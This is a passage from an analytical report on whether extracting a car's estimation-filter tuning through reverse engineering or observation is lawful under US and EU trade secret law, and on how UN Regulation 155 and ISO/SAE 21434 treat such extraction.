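Extraction from a lawfully acquired car is probably legal in many cases. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, breach of a duty of secrecy, or electronic espionage. Its definition of improper means expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive allows anyone to acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess if they have no valid duty to limit the acquisition.

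Contracts can impose such a duty. The directive's preamble allows for agreements that forbid reverse engineering, though national law may limit them. A manufacturer could therefore ban it in its sales, rental or ride terms, which would give the manufacturer a claim against the full-access attacker and a passenger. In the United States, breaking such a term is a breach of contract, but it is less certain whether the breach also makes reverse engineering an improper means. If the recordings came from a request under the EU Data Act, that law's limit on developing competing products also applies.

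A follower has no contract with anyone. Watching a car on a public road looks like the observation that both laws permit, but US courts have sometimes treated observation from a public place as improper. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court ruled against photographers who had taken pictures of an unfinished chemical plant from an aeroplane. The court thought it unreasonable to expect the owner to put a roof over a building site. A manufacturer could argue that it can't hide a moving car either. However, the photographs showed a process that the finished plant was meant to conceal, whereas a car on the road is already in service.

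Both laws protect information only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encryption and protected hardware could therefore help the manufacturer in court even if an attacker gets around them. The manufacturer would also have to show that the rival took the secret by improper means rather than tuning its own filter, and copying is hard to prove.

### Security rules for vehicles

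UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it. As ud din and Ahmed summarize it, manufacturers must show that they have a system for identifying and handling cyber risks during development, production and use. An annex lists threats to consider, including the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle, and measures such as access control. The annex covers an attacker who reads the filter's parameters out of a control unit, but it fits much less well with one who infers them from how the car drives. The regulation also does not require encryption for every internal message.

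ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard that manufacturers commonly use to meet the regulation, lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as properties to protect. Its risk assessment must rate harm to road users in four categories: safety, finances, operation of the vehicle, and privacy. Stolen tuning mainly harms the manufacturer, which may include its own losses in the assessment but is not required to. A car can therefore comply with both the regulation and the standard and still expose everything TaskMaster needs.

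The standard does give some credit for secrecy. Its rating of attack feasibility includes a factor called Knowledge of the Item, which makes an attack count as harder if it requires confidential design data. In ud din and Ahmed's assessment, an attack that needed the filter's gain and innovation covariance was rated low in feasibility, and a version that didn't need them was rated high. A manufacturer that relies on the low rating assumes that outsiders can't obtain the tuning. If a recording of ordinary driving is enough to recover it, the rating is too low. The rating is also misleading wherever attackers can do equal damage without the tuning.
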